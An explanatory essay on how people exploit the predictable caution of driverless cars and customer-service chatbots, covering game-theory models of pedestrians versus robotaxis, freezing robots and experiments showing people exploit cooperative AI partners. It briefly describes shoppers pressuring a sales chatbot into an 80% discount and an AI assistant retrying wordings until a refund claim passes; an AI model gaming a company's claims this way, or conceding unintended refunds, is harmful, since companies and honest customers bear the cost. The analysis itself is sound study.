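# How people exploit the predictable caution of autonomous systems

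## What exploiting a cautious machine means

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts without a person choosing each step. Some of these systems drive on public streets, such as robotaxis, which are taxis with no human driver on board. Others deal with customers, such as chatbots and voice agents that can look up orders, cancel bookings or issue refunds. Their makers have built many of them to give way. A driverless car brakes for anyone in its path, and a service agent may refund a small claim without checking it. People learn these rules, and some use them to cross the road first, stop a car, or get money and discounts.

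A system's *policy* is the rule, written or learned, that determines what it does in each situation. Training shapes a learned policy from examples, so engineers may be unable to write it down. A passer-by can still work out the part that matters by watching a few cars at a crossing. A *cautious policy* makes the system give way, stop or concede when in doubt, because its designers judge too little caution a much worse error than too much.

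A *best response* is the action that serves a person best, given what the other party will do. For a pedestrian in a hurry, the best response is to wait if drivers never stop, but to walk in front of a kind of car that always does. *Exploitation* means using knowledge of a system's policy to gain at the expense of the system, its owner or its users. Someone who would have acted the same way without knowing the policy is not exploiting it. *Exploitability* measures how much a system loses when the people it meets know its policy and make their best response to it. A system can be very exploitable and have lost nothing so far because nobody has learned how it works.

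### Why designers choose caution

Designers face two possible errors, one far more harmful than the other. Suppose a car's sensors detect something that has probability *p* of being a person about to step out. Let *D* be the cost of the short delay from an unneeded stop, and *H* the cost of the injury or death from failing to stop for a real person. Braking has the lower expected cost whenever *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *D*, or equivalently when *p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*). With made-up but plausible figures of $1 for the delay and $1 million for the injury, the car should brake whenever the chance of a person is better than about one in a million, which in practice means braking for nearly everything.

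Companies also answer to regulators, who can act before anyone is injured. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from running driverless cars on any freeway in the state. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that the department acted because three Waymo cars had driven into a construction closure on 5 November and another had tried to pass police officers holding back traffic a day later. Waymo said the encounters at the closure caused no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway rides in all its other markets.

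Small delays don't draw that kind of reaction, at least one at a time. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reviews the company's filings with the California Public Utilities Commission for the third quarter of 2026. They list 161,824 stops at which Waymo's remote staff helped a car, about 4 for every 100 rides, and 201 collisions, including any contact, however minor. That is about 800 assisted stops for each collision. The ratio suggests that a robotaxi company tolerates assisted stops more readily than collisions, though it can't show that the stops prevented any collisions, and many of them may have had nothing to do with caution.

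The same calculation applies to refunds, with smaller amounts. Suppose a customer reports that a $12 item never arrived, and investigating would take $6 of an employee's time. Even if the employee always finds the truth, checking saves money only when more than half of such claims are false. Because a shop also loses business when it accuses an honest buyer, refunding immediately looks even better.

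In both calculations, the designer estimates how often people step out, or how many claims are false, and assumes that launching the system won't change those numbers. Once people do react, a retailer that finds most of its small claims are false can start checking them, but a car still has to brake, however many pedestrians step out on purpose. Braking for the next one delays the car by a few seconds, while not braking may kill someone.

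Excess caution is not always a minor error. Lorinc reports in *Robotaxis raise complex questions about safety, climate, and transit* that city officials in California have seen robotaxis block emergency vehicles. A stop that costs a dollar on a quiet street may do far more harm in front of an ambulance, and the *D* in the formula does not capture this difference.

### Three forms, and what makes them pay

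People exploit cautious systems in three ways. The first is to take priority, as when a pedestrian who would have waited for a human driver steps off the kerb in front of a driverless car because it will brake. The second is to trigger a stop, as when someone puts a traffic cone on the bonnet of a robotaxi and the car stays where it is. The third is to extract a concession (a discount, refund or promise that the company did not intend to give), as when a shopper argues with a sales chatbot until it offers 80% off.

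These exploits differ in their aims and in the damage they cause. A pedestrian who takes priority wants only to go first, and the car drives on a few seconds later. Someone who triggers a stop wants the halt itself, perhaps as a joke or a protest, or to get at the person inside. The car may then enter a minimal risk condition, the safe state (usually a stop) for a car that cannot continue normally, and it may need human help to leave it. Someone who obtains a concession gets money or a promise, which the company can sometimes take back the next day.

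All three pay only under certain conditions:

1. People can learn the policy.
2. The system's response is dependable.
3. The exploiter gains something by it.
4. Nothing bad follows for the exploiter.

A machine's behavior is easier to learn than a person's because so many machines run the same software. A pedestrian who finds out that one human driver is timid still doesn't know how the next will behave. Waymo's recall at the end of November 2026 covered all 4,488 of its cars at once, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). What someone learns from one car in such a fleet probably holds for the others until the next software update.

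That recall also shows that people can't always depend on a car's caution. Waymo issued it because its robotaxis, which people count on to brake for pedestrians, had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A policy can be very cautious about pedestrians and not cautious enough about police signals, so "cautious" describes a system's response to a kind of situation, not the system as a whole. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep meeting situations for which they have no script, and anyone who relies on a car to yield in one of those situations is guessing.

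Even a car with a dependable policy needs distance to stop. In January 2026 a nine-year-old girl ran across a street in front of her school in Santa Monica. Lorinc reports that a Waymo coming the other way detected her and braked hard but still knocked her down, though she got up and made it back to the kerb. She was not exploiting the car's caution, but an adult who steps out on purpose relies on the same brakes, and the bad outcome under the fourth condition may be a collision that the car could not avoid.

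More often, any bad outcome comes from other people. A human driver may shout, get out of the car, or misjudge the gap. Each of these is a credible threat, a possible response that the other party believes will follow, and most of them disappear when the driver's seat is empty. Similarly, a shopper who lies to a person on the telephone risks an awkward conversation that many people would pay $12 to avoid, but a shopper who lies to a chatbot does not.

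One hypothetical case that meets every condition came from community groups in San Francisco. They asked Danielle Lam, Uber's head of California policy, what happens if a woman is fleeing in a robotaxi and her abuser stands in front of it. Lam, whom Lorinc quotes, answered that the vehicle will of course stop, because it is designed to. The abuser needs no technical skill. He only needs to know that the car will stop for him, which almost everyone knows, and the car can do nothing to him in the minutes that matter. Lam said that Uber spends a lot of time thinking about this case.

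### Where the term stops

Someone who exploits a cautious machine leaves it in working order and relies on it to do exactly what its designers meant it to do. Shining a laser into a car's sensors to make it register an obstacle that isn't there may look similar, but it is an attack on the machine. Account theft can also look like exploitation, but a thief who logs in as someone else and orders a refund to a new card profits from a stolen identity, and would do so under a strict policy as well as a lenient one.

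Honest use of a generous rule is the hardest behavior to distinguish from exploitation, because the two can look identical to the company. Suppose two customers report a missing parcel and both get refunds without any questions. One parcel really did go missing, and that customer would have complained to a strict company too. The other customer received the parcel and wrote in only because the company never checks. Intent separates the two cases, and a refund system can't observe it directly.

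Some behaviour is hard to classify as exploitation. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a poll of 1,001 American adults for Parloa, a company that sells AI service agents. More than half admitted trying to get around a chatbot, and 43.9% of those had yelled "human" or "person" into the phone. These callers are using a rule they have learned, and the company pays for the employee who picks up. But if the company made the rule so that callers could get past the chatbot, they are using it as intended. Faking distress would be exploitation if the system moved distressed callers to the front of the queue.

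Exploitation is also not always wrong, since the definition describes only how someone gets a result, not whether they should. A pedestrian on a marked crossing often has legal priority over the car. If drivers have ignored that priority for years and a robotaxi respects it, a pedestrian who now walks out confidently is using a right they already had. A protester who halts a driverless car to object to its presence does exploit its policy, in the sense defined above, and may break a law, but whether the protest is justified depends on the cause and the harm.

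### Who bears the cost

The owner bears the first losses, in refunds and staff time. Lorinc notes that one remote operator may be responsible for many vehicles, so a prank on one street can take the operator's attention away from a real problem on another.

Much of the remaining harm falls on people who had no part in the matter. As the San Francisco groups saw, the passenger in a halted car may be in danger. Drivers, buses and ambulances queue behind it. In customer service, honest customers face higher prices and stricter rules. Because the system cannot easily tell true claims from false ones, any company that tightens its rules does so for everyone, and a customer whose parcel did go missing now has to send photographs and wait a week.

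### How many such systems are in use

Waymo is the clear leader among American robotaxi companies. Popa puts its surface-street trips at more than half a million a week in November 2026, or roughly 110 a week for each car in the recalled fleet. Earlier in the year, the company had reached half a million paid rides a week, double its figure from less than a year before (InsideEVs, *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*). Since September it has offered public rides in 14 cities, after opening in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo says its cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a driver.

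People in California have had to get used to these cars quickly. Waymo carried about 25,000 trips a week there in 2024, according to Lorinc, and about 357,000 a week in September 2026, according to Hubbard. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a report that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. The recall covered 4,488 cars at the end of November, so the 2026 target looks out of reach.

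In China, the largest comparable figures in recent results come from Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go. By October 2026 it was in 30 cities, some only for testing, and it drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles, or about 54 million kilometres, in California alone in the same three months.

Automated customer service is bigger and much harder to count, because most of the numbers come from companies that sell it. The chief executive of Zendesk, which makes customer-service software, says AI already does up to 90% of the company's own customer service (Tutova, 2026, *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90%*). Talkdesk, another vendor, found that 98% of organisations had deployed AI somewhere in their dealings with customers, but only 15% had connected AI agents to their other departments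 to resolve a customer's need from start to finish (Talkdesk announcement in Agile Brand Guide, 2026, *Companies are deploying AI in customer experience faster than they can*).

The 15% figure, though rough, matters more for exploitation, because people have more to gain from arguing with a chatbot that can issue refunds than with one that only answers questions. The latter can give away little except a promise that the company may have to honour.

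Companies are spending more on the second kind. In February the research firm Gartner (2026) reported that 91% of customer-service leaders were under pressure to implement AI. In April and May it surveyed 199 such leaders and found that spending on AI had risen by 38% while their overall budgets grew by 2%. They still rated live chat and the telephone as their most valuable channels, but expected AI chatbots to take first place within two years (Gartner, 2026).

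In a separate survey of 3,566 customers, however, Gartner (2026) found the use of company chatbots statistically unchanged since 2022. People were about three times as likely to take a service problem to an outside AI tool, and 58% of those who use generative AI had already let it complete a task for them. If that habit spreads, customers will not need to learn a company's refund policy themselves, because an assistant could try different wordings until the claim goes through.

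## Why a car that always yields loses its right of way

When a pedestrian and a car arrive at the same stretch of road, each wants the other to give way, but both lose badly if they collide. Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after a contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses.

### The payoffs in seconds

Delay and injury are easier to compare in a single unit. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) use seconds, measuring a harm by how much time a person would give up to avoid it. Suppose that stopping delays either side by 10 seconds, and that a collision is as bad for each of them as losing 1,000,000 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. In this table, the pedestrian's payoff comes first and the car's second.

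| | Car drives on | Car yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | −1,000,000, −1,000,000 | 0, −10 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | −10, 0 | −10, −10 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing their own choice alone. The table has two, one where the car yields and the pedestrian crosses, and one where the car drives on and the pedestrian waits.

In a third equilibrium, both sides choose at random. The pedestrian does equally well on average by crossing or waiting when the car drives on once in 100,000 encounters, and the same is true for the car when the pedestrian steps out that often. Both then stop nearly every time and lose 10 seconds each, which is worse overall than if either always went first.

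The payoffs allow more than one equilibrium, and local custom largely determines which one a street ends up with. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes residents of Rome crossing calmly through traffic while tourists hesitate and then dash. Drivers in Manhattan generally expect pedestrians to assert themselves, while in many other places pedestrians let the cars go first.

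The law has less influence on who goes first than one might expect. Pedestrians in the United States have priority at crosswalks, but the planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball told UC Santa Cruz that this is "almost never enforced". *Expectation vs. Reality* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2024) mentions a crossing in Norway where people's actual behavior was an equilibrium that went against Norwegian traffic law.

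### When crossing pays

A pedestrian only needs to compare the expected losses from waiting and crossing. Let *T* be the time lost by waiting, *C* the harm of a collision expressed as an equivalent loss of time, and *p* the probability that the car fails to yield when someone steps out. Waiting loses *T* for certain and crossing loses *p* × *C* on average, so crossing has the lower expected loss when *p* is below *T*/*C*. If *T* is 10 seconds and *C* is 1,000,000 seconds, that threshold is 1 in 100,000.

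Hardly any driver would choose to run someone over, but pedestrians stay on the kerb because a driver might be drunk, looking at a phone, or thinking about something else. This risk works as a credible threat, although no driver intends it. Suppose human drivers fail to yield once in 20,000 times. Stepping out then saves a pedestrian 10 seconds but loses them 50 on average through the risk of being hit.

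A driverless car removes most of that risk. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers on comparable roads, over more than 220 million miles. If the chance of failing to yield fell by the same 93%, it would drop from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 286,000. The average loss from stepping out would then be 3.5 seconds, so the impatient pedestrian should go.

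That calculation is less reliable than it looks. The 93% figure is based on crashes per mile driven, among people who mostly still treat cars as dangerous, so it doesn't show how often a Waymo fails to stop for someone who steps out on purpose. The starting figure of 1 in 20,000 is invented. With these values of *T* and *C*, a 93% reduction changes the pedestrian's decision only if human drivers fail to stop between once in 7,000 and once in 100,000 times. If they fail more often than that, even the safer car is too risky to step in front of, and if they fail less often, people should already be stepping out in front of every car.

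The result also depends heavily on *C*. Someone who expects a collision to be fatal might put it at a billion seconds, about 32 years, which lowers the threshold to 1 in 100 million. Neither kind of car is likely to be that reliable. *C* also rises with speed. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) uses World Health Organization estimates in which about one in ten injuries is fatal at 30 km/h, half at 45 km/h, and almost all at 70 km/h. A faster car needs more room to stop, so *p* rises too. The argument therefore applies best to slow city streets and hardly at all to fast roads.

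A driverless car's quick reactions give pedestrians more room to step out in front of it. In one of Michieli and Badia's models, a person needs about 2.7 seconds to cross a single lane. A car travelling at 30 km/h covers about 22 metres in that time, so it doesn't need to slow down if it is farther away than that. The model's driverless car starts braking at once, fairly gently, and covers only about 13 metres in the same time. A pedestrian can therefore step out safely when the car is between 13 and 22 metres away and make it slow down. A human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers almost 21 metres, so a pedestrian can safely do this only within a range of less than two metres.

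A person who appears closer than that gets no such protection. In January, a Waymo in Santa Monica knocked down a girl who had come out from behind an SUV. The car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

### Millard-Ball's prediction

The best-known version of this argument is in Millard-Ball's *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). He thought earlier studies of driverless cars had ignored how other road users would respond to them. He focused on crosswalks, where people's behaviour differs most clearly from the rules.

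His argument assumes that the cars are risk-averse, obey the law and have enough distance to see a person and brake. It also assumes that pedestrians know all this, and that they can either recognise a driverless car or count on there being few human drivers around. Companies have commercial as well as moral reasons to make their cars risk-averse. *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, in Maclean's, points out that Volvo and Google had already said they would accept liability for collisions involving their vehicles, which gave them a strong reason to avoid hitting anyone.

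When Millard-Ball ran the game with a human driver, the pedestrian yielded, but with a driverless car, the pedestrian claimed the crossing and won. He told TransportXtra that the cars are "fundamentally unable to win the game of chicken" (*Self driving cars will pave way for people friendly streets says study*). In the table above, a policy of always yielding removes the column in which the car drives on, leaving only the equilibrium in which the pedestrian goes first.

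*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) remarks that a good way to win at chicken is to be a sociopath who prefers death to losing, but no manufacturer can sell a car like that. Pedestrians gain a reason to act unpredictably, because looking as though they might step out can be enough to slow the car. The same author, quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, compares the passenger's ride to driving down a street full of unaccompanied five-year-olds.

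He sketches three futures for cities:

- **Pedestrian supremacy.** People cross wherever they like, and cars crawl through town centres or drop their passengers at the edge. Walking and cycling become the quickest way to get around.
- **Regulation.** Cities remove crosswalks, put fences along the pavement and fine jaywalkers. Liability for a collision falls mainly on the pedestrian who broke the rules.
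- **Human drivers.** Driverless cars are so slow in town that people go on driving themselves, giving up the chance to work or watch films on the way.

Millard-Ball doesn't expect any of the three to win out completely. A mixture seems more likely. In HERE's *Will autonomous cars really improve safety?*, he described one in which cars drive themselves on motorways and hand control back to a person near the city centre. He thought it much less likely that a passenger could take the controls to get past a particular pedestrian, who would probably already be in the road by then.

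One driverless car might also exploit another's caution by cutting in front of it, since the other car will brake. Millard-Ball also imagines 70,000 spectators leaving the Super Bowl, each with a car creeping around the block so that it arrives exactly when its owner does. So many cars circling to spare their owners a short wait would bring traffic to a standstill.

Michieli and Badia extended the idea by letting the mix of traffic vary. In their first model, a cyclist at a zebra crossing can wait, get off and walk, or ride straight across, and can tell which cars are driverless. In the mixed equilibrium, the cyclist always rides out in front of a driverless car but waits for a human driver about 94% of the time. As the share of driverless cars rises, collisions fall and cyclists become more dominant. If every offender expected to pay a fine, cyclists would wait and cars would drive on instead.

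The sizes of these effects mean little because the researchers chose the payoffs, setting the loss from a collision at only 25 times the gain from an unobstructed crossing. The direction of the effects is more trustworthy because it held when they repeated the simulation at other speeds and with noise added to the payoffs.

### Two ways for a robot to freeze

Roboticists had already noticed that very careful machines can get stuck, which Trautman and Krause (2010) called the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once a crowd is dense enough, the robot's planning software classifies every path as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes pointless detours, even though there is usually a way through.

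*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that a robot can fail to find an acceptable route through a crowd even with perfect predictions. Suppose the robot knows exactly where everyone will walk and treats those paths as fixed. It looks for the best route, counting both distance and the penalty for collisions. Each extra person takes up more of the same floor, so the best route can only get worse, and with enough people no acceptable route is left. Uncertainty makes the problem worse, because the margin of error around each person's predicted position grows the further ahead the software looks, and before long the margins cover the whole floor.

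People get through dense crowds because they make room for each other. Two friends walking shoulder to shoulder will separate to let someone pass, but a robot that treats their paths as fixed won't plan a route between them. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) concludes that a robot needs a model of this cooperation to move through a dense crowd.

Trautman's software predicts the paths of the robot and the people together and treats any combination in which two of them come too close as unlikely. It therefore predicts that people will make some room. If one person keeps coming, the evidence eventually outweighs that prediction and the robot goes around. Trautman rejected a design in which the robot assumes that everyone will get out of its way, because that would make it obnoxious and possibly dangerous.

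Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* reports 488 runs over about three months, in which the robot had to cross six metres of floor. A planner with no model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best version, which did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control in crowds of nearly one person per square metre. For safety, an operator stayed within a few metres of the robot, which the researchers admit probably influenced the crowd. Diners also had to notice the robot before they could make room for it. They barely saw the first, slimmer version, so the team gave it a body about the size of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

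*Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) describes a problem in which pedestrians learn that an autonomous car always stops, and so push in front of it. If everyone in a busy area did this, the car would make no progress.

The two failures look alike to a bystander, but they have different causes. The robot in the dining hall froze because it failed to predict that the diners were willing to move, a problem that better prediction can fix. The car in Camara and Fox's version correctly predicts that people will walk in front of it, and stopping is the right response. Better prediction wouldn't help the car, because people would still gain by walking in front of it.

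The first problem could turn into the second. A robot that relies on cooperation but goes around anyone who refuses gives people a reason to refuse. If they do, its software will learn to expect refusal. Camara and Fox therefore want cars to keep some credible threat, using Sequential Chicken, a version of the game of chicken played over many small steps. Fox, Camara and colleagues proposed it in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (2018).

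Whether a car freezes depends on how many pedestrians there are. Suppose it needs five clear seconds to get through a crossing, and pedestrians arrive at random and always go first. If one arrives every ten seconds on average, the car waits about a second and a half. With one every two seconds, the average wait is about 17 seconds, and with one every second it is more than two minutes. David Fields, a transport planner who spoke to UC Santa Cruz, expected cars to come to a complete stop in places like lower Manhattan and the French Quarter of New Orleans. Cars on a suburban street are unlikely to be delayed nearly that much.

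### Doubts about the prediction

The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes that pedestrians who can't tell what kind of car is coming may wait until they are sure it has seen them. They face the average risk of all the cars on the road. With the figures used earlier, 1 in 20,000 for human drivers and 1 in 286,000 for machines, stepping out is worth the risk only when fewer than about one car in seven has a human driver. Waymo's robotaxis are easy to recognise by their roof sensors, so this uncertainty protects them less than it would protect a private self-driving car.

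Even someone who recognises the car may want evidence that it will stop. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) compares a simulated pedestrian with human data, and both the simulated pedestrian and the people start crossing sooner when the car brakes earlier and stops farther from the crossing. A pedestrian who waits for the car to slow down is not forcing it to yield.

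Real driverless cars don't always yield. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes how Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past as he tried to use a marked crosswalk near his home in San Francisco. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, he would take one step off the kerb and then stop to see what the car did. Waymo replied that its cars look for signs that a person intends to cross, such as forward motion, and might not stop if the cars beside them don't.

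This is one man's experience on one street two years ago, and the software has changed since, but it shows how a cautious car can keep some of its priority. If the car responds to signs of commitment, a tentative step may have no effect, and the pedestrian has to walk into its path before knowing whether it will stop, which many people won't do. But polite or nervous people who have the right to cross are left standing at the kerb, and Fowler argues that California law requires cars to stop for anyone in a crosswalk.

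On a two-lane street, the pedestrian needs every car to stop, and a human driver in the second lane brings back the full 50-second expected loss from stepping out. The stopped robotaxi may also hide the pedestrian from that driver. Stopping also endangers the people in the cars, because a driver behind may hit the robotaxi. In 2016 Millard-Ball said that almost all the collisions involving Google's self-driving cars happened when a driver hit them from behind, surprised that they had stopped for a pedestrian. So as long as most cars have human drivers, his prediction applies mainly to narrow streets and to moments when a robotaxi is the only car around.

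### Who gains if pedestrians win

Pedestrians usually already have the right of way over cars at a marked crossing. "In most urban areas, pedestrians have many more rights than they actually assert," Millard-Ball said in CityLab's *How Driverless Cars Could Empower Pedestrians* (2016). Their advantage over a car that always yields is harder to welcome in the middle of a block, where they may not have priority and are delaying the people in the car.

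Millard-Ball sees a chance to build better streets. He suggests shared spaces like the Dutch *woonerf*, a residential street where people on foot may use the whole road. Such spaces become more practical when most cars can be trusted to stop, and parents might let their children play in the street again. Cities could also recover some of the land they use for parking, which can take up nearly a third of urban space, according to UC Santa Cruz.

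Robotaxi companies and people held up in traffic would lose out. People who can't walk far could also lose a good deal if cars had to drop them at the edge of a town centre, although older and disabled people are among those the technology is meant to help. Some human drivers would gain, because they could still make pedestrians wait and also cut in front of driverless cars.

Pedestrians might not keep the priority they gain from cars that always yield. Outside town centres, an easier ride to work could encourage people to live farther away, adding to the sprawl that makes walking difficult. In town centres, officials who saw pedestrians as a nuisance could send them through tunnels or put up the fences described in Millard-Ball's second scenario. Those fences would also block people who had never stepped in front of a car.

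## Why people take advantage of machines more readily than of people

The pedestrian in the game of chicken cares only about lost time and injury, but most people care about more than that. Drivers let strangers out of side roads, and customers hand back extra change, even though they will probably never meet the other person again. If people show machines less of this restraint, a robotaxi or a refund chatbot will lose more than you would predict from the payoffs alone.

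People might cooperate less with a machine to protect themselves, because they expect it to act selfishly. They might also do so to exploit it, because they expect it to cooperate. Designers need to know which reason applies, because a more dependable machine would reassure people who distrust it but would also be less risky to exploit.

### Nine experiments with small sums

Karpus, Krüger and colleagues ran nine experiments to separate the two in *Algorithm exploitation* (2021). They recruited 1,975 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person played one game once, knowing whether their partner was an anonymous human or an AI. They earned 50 cents plus up to $2 depending on the result. The AI was a simple program that cooperated as often as people had cooperated with each other in the same game.

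The clearest result came from the Trust game. The first player can either end the game, which leaves both players with 30 points (60 cents) each, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 points while the first player gets nothing. Sharing therefore costs the second player 30 points.

Among second players, 75% shared when the first player was human and 34% when it was an AI. Distrust can't explain this gap, because the second player already knows that the partner has cooperated. Second players had also expected about as much cooperation from AI partners as from human ones.

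| Game and role | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |
| Reciprocity, last move | 43% | 22% | not asked | not asked |

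The Trust game had 403 players. The next three games had just over 200 each, and in these both players choose at the same time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player earns more by refusing to cooperate, whatever the partner does. In Chicken, both players get 70 points if both give way and nothing if neither does. If only one gives way, that player gets 20 points and the other gets 100. Among players who expected their partner to cooperate, 71% cooperated with a human in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 54% with an AI. In Chicken, the figures were 73% and 57%.

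Players treated the AI worse than a human mainly when they gained by doing so. The Stag Hunt tested whether people simply like beating machines, because a player in that game can finish ahead of a cooperative partner only by giving up money. Two cooperators get 100 points each, while someone who defects always gets 50 and leaves a cooperative partner with nothing. Players cooperated with the AI almost as often as with a human, and the small difference could easily be due to chance.

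The evidence is strongest for the Trust game, where the gap between second players would arise by chance less than once in a million times. The gaps in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken pass the usual 5% threshold in the researchers' one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, but both would narrowly miss it in two-sided tests.

In 2020 the team repeated two of the games with new descriptions of the AI, using 422 players for Trust and 214 for Chicken. They told some players that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented. Exploitation persisted in Trust, but more people than before cooperated in Chicken. The researchers attributed this partly to weaker exploitation and partly to people being generally more cautious and cooperative during the pandemic. So the evidence for exploitation is strongest in games like Trust, where the machine has already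 committed itself, and weakest in Chicken, the game that most resembles two parties meeting on a street.

A first player in the Trust game may cooperate out of self-interest, since sharing pays both sides more than ending the game. Karpus and colleagues therefore designed a game called Reciprocity for their ninth experiment, with 326 players, in which the partner gains nothing by being kind. If player one lets the game go on, player two can either take a safe payment or pass the decision back, risking that payment for no extra reward. Player one then either splits the money at $1 each or takes $2 and leaves nothing. About 50 people playing with a human and about 50 playing with an AI reached this last choice, and those with a human partner shared about twice as often. Nearly all of those who played with the AI had let the game go on, which makes sense only if they expected the AI to be kind.

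### The missing guilt

After each game, players rated how they felt about the outcome. In Reciprocity, those who took everything felt much less guilty when their partner was an AI.

Guilt makes selfish behaviour less attractive. A second player who shares in the Trust game gives up 60 cents, so treating the partner fairly must be worth at least that much to them, whether because of guilt, kindness or habit. Three quarters of the players gave up the money to treat a person fairly, and a third did so for an AI.

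The same guilt can be added to the pedestrian's calculation. With the figures used earlier, stepping out in front of a robotaxi saves an average of 6.5 seconds after allowing for the risk of being hit. A pedestrian would still wait if the guilt of stepping out felt at least as bad as losing 6.5 seconds. If people feel no guilt towards an empty car, they lose that reason to wait.

Karpus and colleagues suggest that guilt and angry looks help keep drivers courteous, and a driverless car can't give anyone an angry look. People may also repay cooperation because they see it as a sacrifice. They may think that a person who gives way has chosen to, but that a machine is only doing what it was built to do. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe the result as an unequal obligation, in which people expect a machine to cooperate but feel less bound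 to return the favour.

Players cooperated less with the AI than with other people, even though they expected the same level of cooperation from both. Lower expectations therefore don't explain the difference, as they mostly do when people cooperate less with outsiders than with members of their own group.

### A different result in Japan

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan who played the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 604 Americans who had already played them. In Japan, 66% of second players in the Trust game shared with a human and 56% with an AI, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 41% cooperated with a human and 42% with an AI.

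The two groups also differed in how guilty they felt. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who exploited a cooperative human rated their guilt at 1.5 on average, and those who exploited an AI rated it at 0.7. Japanese players felt about equally guilty whether they exploited a human or an AI. Their average for an AI was 2.5, higher than the Americans' average for a human. The ratings come only from players who exploited their partner, so they leave out anyone whom guilt stopped. The researchers note that they found only a correlation between guilt and behaviour.

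This doesn't prove that people in Japan treat machines and humans alike. With both games combined, 69% of the relevant players cooperated with a human and 61% with an AI, and the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. The evidence for a difference between the two countries is stronger, but only in the Trust game. The timing could also matter, since the Americans played in 2019 and the Japanese in the summer of 2021, during the pandemic.

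Even if people in Japan don't exploit machines more than they exploit other people, many still exploit them. About 44% of Japanese second players kept all the money when an AI had trusted them. In a city where people treated robotaxis the same way as human drivers, many would still push in front of them.

The researchers offer several possible reasons for the difference, none of them tested. People in Japan may be more willing to believe that robots have feelings, may worry more about their reputation, or may think more readily of a human who could lose out when the machine does. If the results hold outside the laboratory, the team expects driverless taxis to catch on in Tokyo before New York.

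### Playing against language models

The AI in those games was a program that copied average human choices. More recent experiments with large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, have had more mixed results.

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues let ChatGPT make decisions for real participants, who still received the winnings. About 2,900 people played five games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated 49% of the time when ChatGPT was deciding for the other player and 56% when a human was. Distrust played a part. In a version of the Trust game, 74% were willing to trust a human but only 62% were willing to trust ChatGPT, and participants rated the AI as less trustworthy than people.

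Second players in that Trust game sent back only about 8% less when ChatGPT had made the first move, a much smaller effect than the fall from 75% to 34% in the American experiment. One likely reason is that a real person lost the money in the Trust game, though the two studies differ in other ways too.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, came closest to testing a cautious policy. They recruited 1,152 students in China to play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner each round and a chance to exchange messages first. Some students played against other students, and the rest played against GPT-4 agents given one of three characters. The "cooperative" agents kept every promise to cooperate, the "fair" agents broke a few, and the "selfish" agents broke most of theirs.

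Students cooperated as much with the fair agents as with each other, but less with the cooperative agents. They broke more promises to the cooperative agents than to human partners, even though they rated those agents as more trustworthy and fairer, so distrust can't explain the difference. One possible explanation is that, over ten rounds, students could learn that a cooperative agent would never defect, which made it safe to defect against, while they couldn't be sure of this with a fair agent. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly, and they describe the link between occasional broken promises and higher cooperation as a correlation.

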